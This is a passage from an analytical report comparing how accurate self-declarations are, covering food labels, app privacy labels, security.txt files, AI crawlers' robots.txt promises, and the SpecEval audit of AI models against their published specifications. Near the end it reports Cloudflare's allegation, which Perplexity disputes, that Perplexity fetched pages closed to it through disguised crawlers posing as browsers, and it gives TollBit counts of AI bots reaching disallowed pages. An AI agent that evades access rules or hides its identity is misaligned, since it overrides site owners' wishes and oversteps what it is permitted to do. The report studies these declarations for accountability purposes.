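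The federal ban on partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, can't account for Shangguan and colleagues' 64% estimate, because they searched for studies in 2014 and FDA decided on the ban only in 2015. Likewise, the label shouldn't get credit for reductions that came after the ban. Denmark went straight to a legal limit on trans fat in 2004. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) cites an estimate that the limit prevented about 26 deaths from heart disease per 100,000 people a year. A limit protects people who never read labels, and it doesn't depend on makers fearing lost sales.

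### Figures and verdicts

The American label lists grams and percentages, which the reader has to interpret. Other countries put a simpler label on the front of the pack. Some of these labels repeat a few figures, while "interpretive" labels show an assessment of the product, such as a red traffic light, a star rating or a high-sugar warning.

Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan reviewed 39 articles on how makers respond to front-of-pack labels. All but one of the articles on how interpretive labels affect recipes found some change. Two studies of labels with plain figures found none, though two studies are limited evidence. A further study compared foods carrying traffic-light labels with foods carrying plain figures, and found a consistent fall in sodium only in those with traffic lights. Shangguan and colleagues had found no consistent difference between types of label, but they had so few recipe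 studies that they were unlikely to detect one.

Chile's compulsory warning labels had some of the largest effects. Sugar fell by more than 30% on average in sweetened drinks and by 15% in breakfast cereals, though saturated fat changed little. Food makers had reason to worry about the warnings. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which pooled over 100 articles, found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels.

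Voluntary schemes did less, partly because makers chose which products to label. In Australia and New Zealand, companies may display a rating of up to five stars. *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation* (Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues, 2020) found the stars on over 35% of products that earned four or more, but on under 15% of those that earned two or fewer. Compared with unlabelled products, those that adopted the label cut sodium by 4.0% in New Zealand and 1.4% in Australia. The unhealthiest products improved most once they had the label, but they were the least likely to have it. Companies also seem to prefer labels that don't rate their products. Two years after two voluntary labels started in Britain, the food industry's own label, which gave only figures, was on 62% of products and the traffic light label was on 30%.

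The Australian and New Zealand study has a weakness that the British pay gap research avoided. Bablani and colleagues took their nutrient figures from the backs of the packets. If a company had lowered the printed sodium figure without changing the food, they would have counted an improvement, because only a laboratory test could have revealed the difference.

### What laboratories found

Canadian inspectors tested 1,010 products from shops, bakeries and restaurants between 2006 and 2010. Fitzpatrick, Arcand and colleagues (2014) obtained the results through information requests and published them in *Accuracy of Canadian Food Labels for Sodium Content of Food*. In 16.7% of the products, at least one nutrient exceeded its declared value by more than 20%. The failure rate was 18.4% for sodium and 4.3% for trans fat.

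Inspectors graded a product "unsatisfactory" only if it contained more of a nutrient than its label declared, so every failing label necessarily made its product look better than it was. The averages are better evidence that labels erred in the products' favor. On average, a portion contained 17.6 milligrams more sodium (about 7%) and 10.6 more calories (about 8%) than its label declared. Labels for sugar and for both kinds of fat were right on average. None of this proves dishonesty, since a bakery's ingredients and portions vary from day to day. The inspectors also followed up complaints, so the labels in their sample may be less accurate than those on Canadian food as a whole.

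Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that trans fat labels were more accurate because of a government monitoring programme and closer attention from industry. They also report that the inspection agency had since stopped monitoring label accuracy. The law still required accurate labels, but a false label had become much less likely to have consequences.

Results from Bangladesh were much worse. Shaheen, Shamim and colleagues (2023), in *Commonly consumed processed packaged foods in Bangladesh are unhealthy*, bought 24 popular branded products from grocery stores around the country and sent samples to an accredited laboratory in India. Bangladeshi law requires labels to declare salt and sugar, but five products omitted salt and five omitted sugar. Of the 19 that declared salt, nine were within the European Union's tolerance, which the study set at 20% either way. Five of the 19 that declared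 sugar were within it. One brand of crisps had less than half the protein stated on its label.

The Canadian and Bangladeshi results are not directly comparable, because the Bangladeshi sample was tiny and its test counted errors in both directions. The figures missing from labels still suggest that few officials were checking, since an official could spot such omissions without opening the packet.

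### Rounding and cutoffs

A maker can also mislead shoppers without printing a false number. Under American rules, a label that declares trans fat must round any amount below half a gram per serving down to zero. HealthDay's *Trans Fat on Food Labels* (2006) pointed out when the rule took effect that a food with 0.4 grams per serving can be labeled as having zero. Four servings contain 1.6 grams, nearly three-quarters of the 2.2-gram daily limit that Shaheen and colleagues take from the World Health Organization.

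The rounding rule also affects which improvements a company has reason to make. A company can list 0 grams of trans fat after cutting the amount from 0.6 grams to 0.4, but must still list 2 after a cut from 3 grams to 2, which helps its customers far more.

Makers also have a little discretion over serving size. The regulations base it on a standard reference amount, so a company can't invent a tiny serving. But if one biscuit weighs between 50% and 67% of the reference amount, the maker may count either one or two as a serving. Suppose the reference amount is 30 grams and each biscuit weighs 18 grams and contains 0.3 grams of trans fat. The label shows 0 grams if a serving is one biscuit and 0.5 grams if it is two. A careful shopper could still find a clue in the ingredient list, which has to name partially hydrogenated oil.

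An FDA official told The Washington Times that the agency chose half a gram because small amounts are hard to measure and because it already used that threshold for saturated fat. A spokesman for the Grocery Manufacturers Association said that products labelled zero probably contained far less than half a gram. The Canadian tests give him some support, though Canada has its own rounding rules. Most products there had more trans fat than their labels declared, but by an average of only 0.09 grams per portion.

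Warning labels have a similar weakness. Interpretive labels are effective because they have a clear cutoff, but companies can stop improving a product once it is below that cutoff. In three Chilean studies, conducted one or two years after the warnings became compulsory, makers had mostly changed products that were already close to the cutoff, and only enough to get below it. If a warning applies above 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams, a cereal with 11 grams can avoid it with a small change, but one with 30 grams would need a completely different recipe, and its maker may decide to accept the warning.

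The food did change, and a 30% fall in the sugar in soft drinks is large, so dismissing all this as gaming would be too harsh. But counting the products that lost their warning would exaggerate the gain to health.

### Why AI declarations are harder to check

Researchers can check nutrition labels because sodium is measured in the same unit in every product, and food regulators specify the serving size, the sampling procedure and the preferred laboratory methods. This allowed researchers to buy snacks in Bangladesh, have them tested in India and compare the results with the packet. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.2 Sol can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed unit for measuring self-improvement.

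Added sugar labels are a closer parallel to statements about AI. A laboratory can measure the total sugar in a fruit yoghurt, but it can't readily tell how much came from the fruit and how much the maker added. For products that contain both kinds of sugar, American rules therefore require makers to record how much they add, keep the records for at least two years, and show them to the FDA on request. If a maker fails to keep the records, the food is legally misbranded. Many important statements about AI are also hard to check from the finished product, because they concern what happened during training or testing.

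A small error can also do more harm in an AI developer's declaration than on a nutrition label. A label that understates sodium by 15% does little damage in any one meal, so regulators can tolerate it. If a developer slightly overstates how reliably its model refuses to help with weapons, the model may help in a case where the harm is severe.

Companies can also usually change food more easily than a trained model. Muth and colleagues cite estimates that a new recipe costs from $5,000 to over $4 million per product, but a baker can swap one oil for another and still sell much the same biscuit. A developer has no equally simple way to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model without affecting useful ones. It can more easily add a filter or train the model to refuse certain requests. If AI companies respond as food makers did, declarations will change these added safeguards more than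 the model's underlying capabilities.

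## What happened when app developers wrote their own privacy labels?

App privacy labels are modeled on nutrition labels and use the same layout for every app. But unlike the contents of a food packet, the data they describe goes to computers that outsiders can't inspect.

Websites had tried something similar almost twenty years earlier with the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, a 2002 standard that let a site describe its handling of data in a form that software could read. Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser used a short version, a string of codes that a site sent along with its cookies (small files that let it recognise returning visitors), to decide which cookies to block. The browser could not check whether the codes were true, so website owners had a reason to publish whatever string kept their cookies working. In 2010 Pedro Leon and co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University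 reported errors in the codes of about a third of the roughly 33,000 sites they examined. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that people had recommended as a way around the blocking. The researchers could detect only codes that were malformed or contradicted themselves, so they would have missed false codes that were valid and consistent.

### What the developer fills in and what the store checks

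Apple introduced its privacy label in December 2020. Developers sort the data their app collects into three categories: "Data Used to Track You" (which other companies may receive), "Data Linked to You" (which is tied to the user's identity) and "Data Not Linked to You". They choose from 32 data items, such as email address or precise location. For data in the last two categories, they also choose from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. Developers whose app collects nothing select "Data Not Collected" and can skip the rest.

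Users see the categories and broad types of data on the app's page, below the ratings and reviews, but have to tap to see the purposes and exact items. Apple defines "collect" fairly narrowly, counting data only if it leaves the phone in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for an extended period. The developer must also declare data collected by other companies' code in the app.

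Apple tells developers to keep their labels accurate, but *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes Apple's official statement that it has not verified what they enter. Apple does enforce filing, though slowly. It blocks updates to an app without a label, but an app that was in the store before the requirement doesn't need one until it is updated. The share of apps with a label rose from 42% in July 2021 to 86% in November 2025, according to *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues).

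Google followed in 2022 with the Data Safety section of its Play Store. Developers state there which of 38 types of data their app collects, which it shares with third parties, for what purposes, and how they keep the data secure. They usually also need a separate privacy policy. Developers write both themselves, and nobody systematically compares either one with what the app does.

### Sales after a label appeared

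Economists could measure the effect of Apple's policy unusually well, because many iPhone apps have an Android version that offers the same service and had no label at the time. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) followed 7,692 popular American apps on both systems from January 2020 to August 2021. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and its revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%.

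Downloads fell most where one would expect if people were reading the labels. The quarter of apps that collected the fewest types of data had no significant fall in downloads. Apps that declared tracking lost about 10% more downloads than apps that declared none. Collecting data for third-party advertising reduced downloads, but collecting it to make the app work had no clear effect. Market leaders lost less, perhaps because their users had fewer alternatives. Because most labels arrived with a new version of the app, Bian and colleagues also checked ordinary updates from a year or two earlier and found that they had not reduced downloads.

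A second Apple policy may explain some of the labels' apparent effect. On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission, in a pop-up, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The last four months of the study period came after that date. Jin (2023), an economist who discussed an earlier version of the paper, asked how much of the effect came from the pop-up.

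Jin pointed out that the prompt also made it harder to tell which advert had led to a download. A developer that can't tell which adverts work may buy fewer for iPhones, and downloads would then fall even if nobody had read a label. Apps that rely on tracking would probably lose the most downloads, so the larger losses among apps that collect a lot of data could come from either the labels or the prompt.

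The timing suggests that the labels had some effect. Each day for the first two weeks after labels became compulsory, 300 to 500 of the sampled apps published one. An app's downloads began to fall as soon as its label appeared, which for most apps was months before the prompt. But the gap between iPhone and Android kept widening until the end of the study, and the prompt may explain much of that later decline. Bian and colleagues tested many variations, such as leaving out the Christmas weeks, but none that left out the weeks after the prompt began. They reported the same two figures when they presented the work in 2024.

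*Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022) used a shorter window, comparing the store rankings of leading iPhone apps in the 30 days before and after each label appeared. Top free apps slipped by about 0.5% in their category's ranking when they disclosed data in any one of the three categories, and paid apps showed no significant change. The effect is small, although a slip near the top of a chart can mean many fewer downloads. The study also had no Android comparison. The two studies suggest that labels reduce sales of apps that collect a lot of data, but probably by less than 14% on their own.

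### The price of an honest label

Even a modest loss of customers gives developers a reason to lie if nobody checks the label. A developer that would lose customers by admitting to tracking can keep them by selecting "Data Not Collected" instead. In terms of the lying condition discussed earlier, the gain from a false statement is substantial and the chance of detection is low.

Tracking also brings in advertising money. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) studied 852 apps that sell advertising space and are available on both Apple's and Google's systems. Advertisers pay more per advert when an app passes them the phone's device ID, a code that lets them recognise the same user over time. On American iPhones they paid 74% more. An app that passed on the ID for 60% of its adverts there would earn about 44%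 more per advert on average (0.6 × 74%) than if it never passed on the ID.

Apps that shared IDs while their labels denied it earned on average 10% more advertising revenue on Apple than they would have without sharing, and 70% more on Google. Most apps gained less than 10% on Apple.

For a crude comparison based on these figures, suppose an iPhone app would earn $100 from advertising without tracking and $110 with it. If the developer declares the tracking and loses a tenth of its users as a result, it earns $99, slightly less than it would have earned without tracking. If the developer tracks users but denies doing so, it keeps the full $110. The two percentages come from different apps and years, and a lost download isn't quite the same as a lost user, but the example shows how an unchecked label can put an honest developer at a disadvantage.

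### How many labels are wrong?

Kesler and colleagues list six earlier studies of label accuracy, which found problems in 16% to 88% of apps. Much of the variation arises because researchers compare the labels with different things. Xiao and colleagues recorded the data that iPhone apps sent over the internet. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) compared Android labels with the same apps' privacy policies. Kesler and colleagues used records from a company that buys advertising space.

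| Study | Store | Apps | Label compared with | Apps with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | 5,102 | Data leaving the phone | 67% (3,423 apps) |
| Khatun and colleagues | Google | 6,051 | The app's privacy policy | Over 90% |
| Kesler and colleagues | Apple | 836 | Device IDs passed to advertisers | 17% |
| Kesler and colleagues | Google | 807 | Device IDs passed to advertisers | 33% |

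Xiao and colleagues came closest to a laboratory test. They downloaded 366,685 apps and picked out those that asked the iPhone for sensitive data, such as location, or whose label disagreed with their privacy policy. From a sample of these, they managed to run 5,102. Software tapped and swiped through each app for three minutes on a modified iPhone, recording what the app requested from the phone and what it sent out. If the phone gave an app a device ID and the same string appeared in the outgoing traffic, they counted the ID as sent. A trained classifier used clues such as who owned the receiving server to infer why the data was sent. Finally, they compared the results with each app's label.

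The most common fault was omission. The team found 3,281 apps that sent data missing from their label, 1,628 that gave a wrong purpose, and 677 that gave only some of the purposes. An app could have more than one fault. In 347 cases, the label listed the purpose as making the app work when the data was used for advertising.

The 67% figure doesn't apply to Apple's whole store, because the team looked for apps that handled sensitive data or already showed an inconsistency. The software also missed some mismatches. It found them in 49 of 81 apps, while students who explored the apps by hand found them in 64. About one in ten of the software's detections was a false alarm. Some of the omissions were fairly minor. Developers most often left out diagnostic information such as screen size, which is less revealing than location, though companies can combine such details to recognise a phone. Traffic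 shows only that an app sent data, so an outsider can't see whether the recipient kept it long enough to count as "collecting" it.

The figure of over 90% from Khatun and colleagues is weaker evidence of false labels, although it sounds worse. They used a language model to extract from each policy which of 14 categories of data the app collected and which it shared. The policy and the label disagreed in about a third of the resulting 28 comparisons per app. With that many comparisons, even if only one in ten disagreed, independently of the others, 95% of apps would still have at least one mismatch. The language model also made mistakes. In a test on 100 apps, roughly one in ten of the categories it picked out was wrong.

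A privacy policy is also a self-declaration. Most of the mismatches involved data that the policy mentioned and the label left out, and in some cases the policy was probably the less accurate of the two. One developer told Alsahdi and colleagues that he used the same policy for all his games, and others wrote policies that covered features they had not built yet. An accurate label would seem to leave data out when compared with such a policy.

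### Which apps comply?

Kesler and colleagues asked a narrower question, so their answer is easier to interpret. They checked whether advertisers received the device ID from apps whose developers had declared on the label that they didn't share it for advertising. They counted an app as non-compliant if the ID came with more than 5% of its advertising slots, which allows for occasional technical faults. Almost 40% of the 852 apps were non-compliant at least once on either store.

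Older apps complied more often. So did apps with over ten million installations, though that pattern was less clear. Apps were non-compliant about 4 percentage points less often when serving users in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Casino games complied least often. Popularity and user ratings made no clear difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that companies with a reputation to protect will declare honestly without being checked.

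The difference between the stores may be due as much to technology as to developers' honesty. Since Apple introduced its tracking prompt, iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to track, and advertisers received an ID with only 31% of advertising slots on Apple, compared with 78% on Google. Developers who declare that their iPhone app doesn't share the ID will often be right simply because users refused permission. For more than 30% of the apps, developers disclosed the sharing in one store but not in the other.

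All the apps in the sample earned some of their revenue from advertising, and about three-quarters were games, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of apps, such as banking apps.

### Lying, or not knowing

Most app developers add ready-made components from other companies, known as software development kits (SDKs), to show adverts, count users or send notifications. An SDK can collect data that the developer never sees, but the app's privacy label still has to cover it.

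Companies that supply components for apps often publish guides that tell developers what to put on the label. Xiao and colleagues compared 18 of these guides with the traffic from the components and found 14 faulty, of which nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location at all. A developer who followed the guide would have published a false label in good faith. Facebook wrote in its guide that it "may" receive various kinds of data, and 694 of the 908 apps that contained its component did not declare the data that the component collected.

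Interviews with developers also point to ignorance. Alsahdi and colleagues emailed 7,000 developers, received 128 replies and interviewed 19. Almost all were confident their labels matched what their apps did, but most had no formal way to check. One said of outside components, "we're not the ones actually seeing the data". Another compared filling in the form to filing taxes and had no idea for months whether the answers were right. In larger companies the legal team sometimes chose the label, and the engineers who knew the code didn't look at the label.

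Some developers also thought Apple had already done the checking. One said that once Apple approves an app, "we just assume it's good to go". If Apple checks little, its approval makes matters worse by giving developers who trust it less reason to check for themselves.

However, interviews are a poor way to find developers who lied, because anyone who had knowingly published a false label had good reason to ignore the email. Fewer than 2% of the developers replied, and most of those worked alone or for small companies. Evidence from the apps themselves suggests that ignorance doesn't explain all the false labels. Xiao and colleagues found a trade union's app that sent members' social security numbers to a notification service without declaring it. That service receives such details only if the app's own developer writes code to send them. They also found 169 apps that passed sensitive data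 through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules may not require a declaration. One of these, a bank's app, included the user's exact coordinates in the web address it opened.

Kesler and colleagues found that apps shared device IDs in some countries and through some advertising exchanges but not others, and they suggest that this may be deliberate. But an advertising company's component might instead apply different settings in Europe without the app developer knowing. Still, it is hard to believe that developers are unaware of device IDs in general, since the IDs affect how much advertisers pay them.

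Some developers lie on their labels and some don't know what their apps collect, but many probably just don't look very hard. The form makes this easy, because developers who choose "Data Not Collected" don't have to give any further details. By mid-2023 about 30% of apps had that label. Alsahdi and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97% of apps with it had a privacy policy that described some data collection. They suspect that developers choose it when an update forces them to fill in the form and they aren't sure of the answer. It also makes an app look best, and one developer said that declaring no data collection made Apple approve new versions much faster.

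Penalties might deter a developer that lies on its privacy label, but a developer that doesn't know what its app's components do needs better information from the companies that supply them. A company that deploys another firm's AI model likewise needs better information from that firm.

### Labels that nobody updates

Even an accurate label goes out of date when the app changes. Alsahdi and colleagues followed the labels of 926,240 iPhone apps from July 2021 to October 2024, and only 51,364 apps, less than 6%, changed theirs. Among apps that had a label, the share works out at under 7%. Of the apps that changed their labels, 87% did so only once. By November 2025, the share of apps that had changed their labels had reached 9.6%.

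A label that never changes may still be correct. Some developers said their apps had never collected anything, and many apps are probably abandoned. But the developer quoted in the study's title didn't know why anyone would change a label, and another admitted his less popular apps probably had outdated labels.

Most label changes declared more data. In 41.7% of them, the developer newly declared tracking, and in 27.4% the developer gave up the "Data Not Collected" label. Some of these apps had begun to collect more. One developer had switched from anonymous to targeted adverts because they paid better. Other developers were correcting an old mistake, and the labels alone don't show which explanation is more common. The changes didn't clearly bring labels into line with privacy policies. When apps changed the categories of data they declared, the labels of 9,637 moved closer to their policy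 and those of 10,981 moved further away.

Apple's actions seem to have prompted many of the updates. The share of apps that had ever changed their label rose from 2.9% in May 2023 to 5.2% in January 2024. In that period Apple announced "privacy manifests", which help app developers find out what data outside components collect. Other things may have changed at the same time, but some developers said Apple's tools had helped them. One had corrected an original label after reading a privacy report generated by Apple's programming software. This fits the view that many false labels come from a lack of information.

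### Did apps collect less data?

None of these studies shows that labels reduced data collection. Bian and colleagues come closest to the question, since a developer that loses sales has a reason to collect less. But when they tracked the labels of leading apps month by month, an average of 0.57% of apps added data items and 0.21% removed some. They leave open whether companies would adjust over a longer period. Jin asked why labels changed so little if customers and investors had reacted as strongly as the paper reported. Perhaps changing a business model built on advertising costs more than the lost downloads.

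Changes in privacy labels are a poor measure of changes in developers' conduct, just as changes in printed sodium figures are a poor measure of changes in the food. A better test would be to record what data the same apps sent before and after December 2020, with their Android versions as a comparison.

Apple's tracking prompt is a stronger measure than a label because apps must ask for the user's permission. Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years after Apple introduced the prompt and found that data collection went up, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*.

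## Do declarations hold better when outsiders can test them?

Researchers who tested app privacy labels had to modify an iPhone, and even then they couldn't follow the data once it reached somebody else's server. Some declarations are much easier to test. Anyone can write to the address in a website's security.txt file and see whether the message arrives. A website's owner can check the site's logs to see whether an AI company's software stayed away from pages the owner had closed to it. Anyone with a chatbot account can compare the model's answers with the rules its developer has published. If the risk of exposure makes companies more honest, these three declarations should be more accurate than most.

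### An address for reporting flaws

People who find a security flaw in a website often can't work out whom to tell, so the flaw may go unreported. Foudil and Shafranovich (2022), in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, set out a simple remedy, which engineers usually call RFC 9116. The site's owner puts a short text file in a standard place, where both people and software can find it. For an imaginary company, it might look like this:

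```
# Please report security flaws to this address
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:00Z
Preferred-Languages: en, nl
```

The only required fields are Contact, which can be an email address, phone number or web page, and Expires, the date after which readers should no longer rely on the file. The expiry date is a sensible precaution against the problem app stores have with old privacy labels, because readers can tell when nobody has looked at the file for years.

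An outsider can detect a dead email address by writing to it. For *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) surveyed the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, about how they handle reports of security flaws. When they found no security contact, they guessed "security@" followed by the company's domain, and 12 of these 26 messages bounced. Of the ten other companies for which they found dedicated security addresses, four answered the questionnaire, although many such addresses are meant only for reports of flaws.

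A message that arrives may still go unread, so a tester who wants to know whether anyone acts on it has to report a real flaw and wait. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) did this with an email vulnerability and compared how organisations handled the report with what they had promised in their own policies. This takes much more work than sending a test email, because the researchers first have to find a flaw that affects many organisations.

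### Few files, many mistakes

A security.txt file costs almost nothing to publish, but most sites don't have one. For *Who You Gonna Call?* (2021), Poteat and Li checked the 100,000 most popular websites about once a week for 15 months, with one short interruption. Findlay and Abdou scanned the top million for *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification* (2022). The web monitoring company URIports later scanned the top million too, for *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* and *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025).

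| Study | Period | Sites | Share with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poteat and Li | 2020–21 | Top 100 | 11–16% |
| Poteat and Li | 2020–21 | Top 1,000 | 8–10% |
| Poteat and Li | 2020–21 | Top 100,000 | About 1% |
| Findlay and Abdou | December 2021 | Top million | 0.49% |
| URIports | April 2024 | Top million | 0.7% |
| URIports | 2025 | Top million | 1.25% |

Larger sites probably adopt the file more often because they have staff to handle the reports. Poteat and Li also found that 5.2% of the sites that had a file later removed it, perhaps after receiving spam or poor reports. Some owners wrote their address as "security [at] example dot org" to hide it from spammers, but this also hides it from the software the format was designed for.

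Mistakes are common. Only 1.7% of the domains with a file gave an expiry date, partly because early drafts of the standard made it optional. The standard went through 13 versions in about four years. Findlay and Abdou found that the vast majority of files followed outdated versions, some over three years old, and that many contained misspelled or invented fields. By April 2024, two years after the final version came out, just 19% of the domains with a file met its rules, according to URIports.

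Most of these mistakes probably don't stop anyone from reporting a flaw. In Poteat and Li's study, more than a third of the domains that listed an email address left out the "mailto:" prefix, which may confuse software but not a person. Nearly 7% of domains had no Contact field, but most of those linked to Open Bug Bounty, a service that forwards reports. Only about 1% gave no contact in any standard form.

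None of these counts shows whether having the file gets flaws fixed faster. The argument that it does is indirect. Poteat and Li point out that earlier campaigns to warn website owners led to many repairs, and that difficulty finding the right contact was one of the main obstacles. A published address should remove that obstacle. But companies that publish one may also have better security teams, so simply comparing repair times could overstate the file's effect. A fairer test would be to report the same flaw to similar organisations with and without the file.

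### When a rule requires a contact

Adoption of security.txt files rose far faster among the DAX companies than on the web as a whole, from 10 of the 40 companies in spring 2023 to 35 in January 2025. The companies were already large and rich in 2023, so size and wealth alone probably don't explain the rise. Upcoming European Union security rules may have contributed, though Germany had not yet written one of the main ones into national law. Of the eight companies that answered Neef and colleagues' questions, two mentioned legal compliance as a benefit or goal. The researchers also say their own 2023 survey may have prompted some companies to act.

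Companies can publish the declaration before they are ready to honour it. One company had put up the file as a quick first step while it was still building a process for handling the reports. Across the sample, seven companies that offered no visible contact in 2023 had a file two years later but no published disclosure programme. Such a file can still be useful without a formal programme if the address it gives reaches a competent engineer.

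In May 2023 the Dutch government put security.txt on its "comply or explain" list, which requires public bodies to use the format or give a reason for not using it. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as smart speakers, to publish a contact for reporting flaws, though not in any particular file format. They must also state when a person who reports a flaw can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

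The British rule about timing makes the declaration easier to test. A manufacturer that publishes only an email address implies that someone will answer but not by when, so nobody can say when it has broken that promise. If it promises to acknowledge reports within five days, anyone who reports a flaw can check whether it met the deadline.

### Crawlers that promise to stay out

A company gains nothing by neglecting its security.txt file, so it has little reason to lie in one. AI companies have more at stake when they describe their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training models or answering questions. Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages, but compliance is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026) stresses that robots.txt enforces nothing on the site's own server, and describes later files in the same style, including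 security.txt, as "declarations with nothing behind them".

An AI company makes a self-declaration when it says its crawlers obey robots.txt. A site owner can test this by disallowing a page for a crawler in robots.txt, then checking the server log for the crawler's user agent, the name each visitor normally leaves.

In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published such a test, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that the AI search company Perplexity was still reaching pages they had closed to it. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when staff asked about the sites' contents. Cloudflare reported that after the block, requests came from software posing as a Chrome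 browser, using internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It put this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name.

Perplexity disputed the finding. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, the company replied that the traffic might have come from BrowserBase, an outside service it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, or that Cloudflare had simply wanted publicity. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page at a user's request isn't a crawler in the traditional sense. Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity had made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

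Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It also relied partly on machine learning to attribute the disguised traffic. Perplexity could well be right about the size of that traffic, but its reply explains the test domains less easily, because their contents had reached Perplexity somehow. If BrowserBase fetched the pages on Perplexity's behalf, the site owner's request had still failed.

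### OpenAI changes the promise

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT and found no fault. ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, read the robots.txt file and stopped when the file disallowed access. Cloudflare cited OpenAI as an example of good practice.

Four months later, on 9 December 2025, OpenAI narrowed the promise, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Its documentation had said that robots.txt instructions applied to all three of its bots: GPTBot, which gathers training data; OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for search; and ChatGPT-User, which visits pages at a user's request. OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from that statement and now says that because users initiate these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

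No log entry could prove that sentence false, because it is consistent with ChatGPT-User either staying out of a closed page or going in. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI writes without qualification that its crawlers respect robots.txt and stop immediately when a site disallows them. The two statements are compatible if ChatGPT-User doesn't count as a crawler, and the guidance mainly concerns two other bots. But an advertiser who read only that page could easily assume it covers ChatGPT-User too.

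Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reported in August 2026 that Perplexity also says its user-requested fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. So site owners have to read each company's documentation to learn what the same line in the file will do.

### What the server logs show

The most regular measurements come from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. In TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt had closed to them, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the fourth quarter and that ChatGPT was the worst offender.

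TollBit reported that about 15% of identified page fetchers on European sites reached closed pages in the first half of 2026. That figure covers only Europe and only bots that fetch pages for users, so the drop from the earlier 30% figure doesn't show that behaviour improved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

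TollBit counts every visit to a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. That count is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether robots.txt works, but it is a poor measure of whether companies tell the truth. For example, a visit by ChatGPT-User in 2026 may not contradict anything OpenAI said at the time. Testing accuracy would require comparing each visit with the operator's statement on that date.

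A low count of violations can also mislead. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a bot can't violate a rule a site hasn't set. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so a low count in Europe might only mean that few site owners there had heard of the bot.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which bots were less likely to obey robots.txt when its instructions were stricter. A crawler's compliance with lenient instructions is therefore weak evidence that it will obey strict ones.

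Logs also depend on bots identifying themselves truthfully. An impostor can use OpenAI's user agent, which is why OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that its main bots use. A bot that poses as a person's browser may not be counted. Whether software has to identify itself is also disputed. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against an AI shopping agent, in a case about the developer's decision not to identify it as an agent. The injunction was a temporary order, so the ruling didn't settle whether software must identify itself.

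Cloudflare has moved from asking bots to stay away to blocking them. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and user-requested fetchers from pages with adverts on newly added domains. Its network covers more than 20% of web domains, so a bot that loses Cloudflare's approval loses access to much of the web. Cloudflare imposed a version of this penalty on Perplexity in 2025 by removing it from the list of verified bots.

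### Testing a model against its maker's rules

It is easier to test whether a crawler fetches a page than whether a model follows a behaviour specification, which covers thousands of situations and includes many rules about tone or judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, bans extremist content but also tells the model to express "rational optimism". Anthropic publishes its specification, which it calls a constitution, and also uses it in training.

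Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against these documents. It worked as follows:

1. They split each document into separate statements about how the model should behave.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented situations in which each statement would matter and wrote prompts to test it. For rational optimism, one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.
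3. They selected 20 prompts per statement, aiming for a mixture that would draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small sample by hand.
4. The model under test answered each prompt.
5. A model acting as judge read the statement, with examples of good and bad answers, and marked each response as compliant or not.

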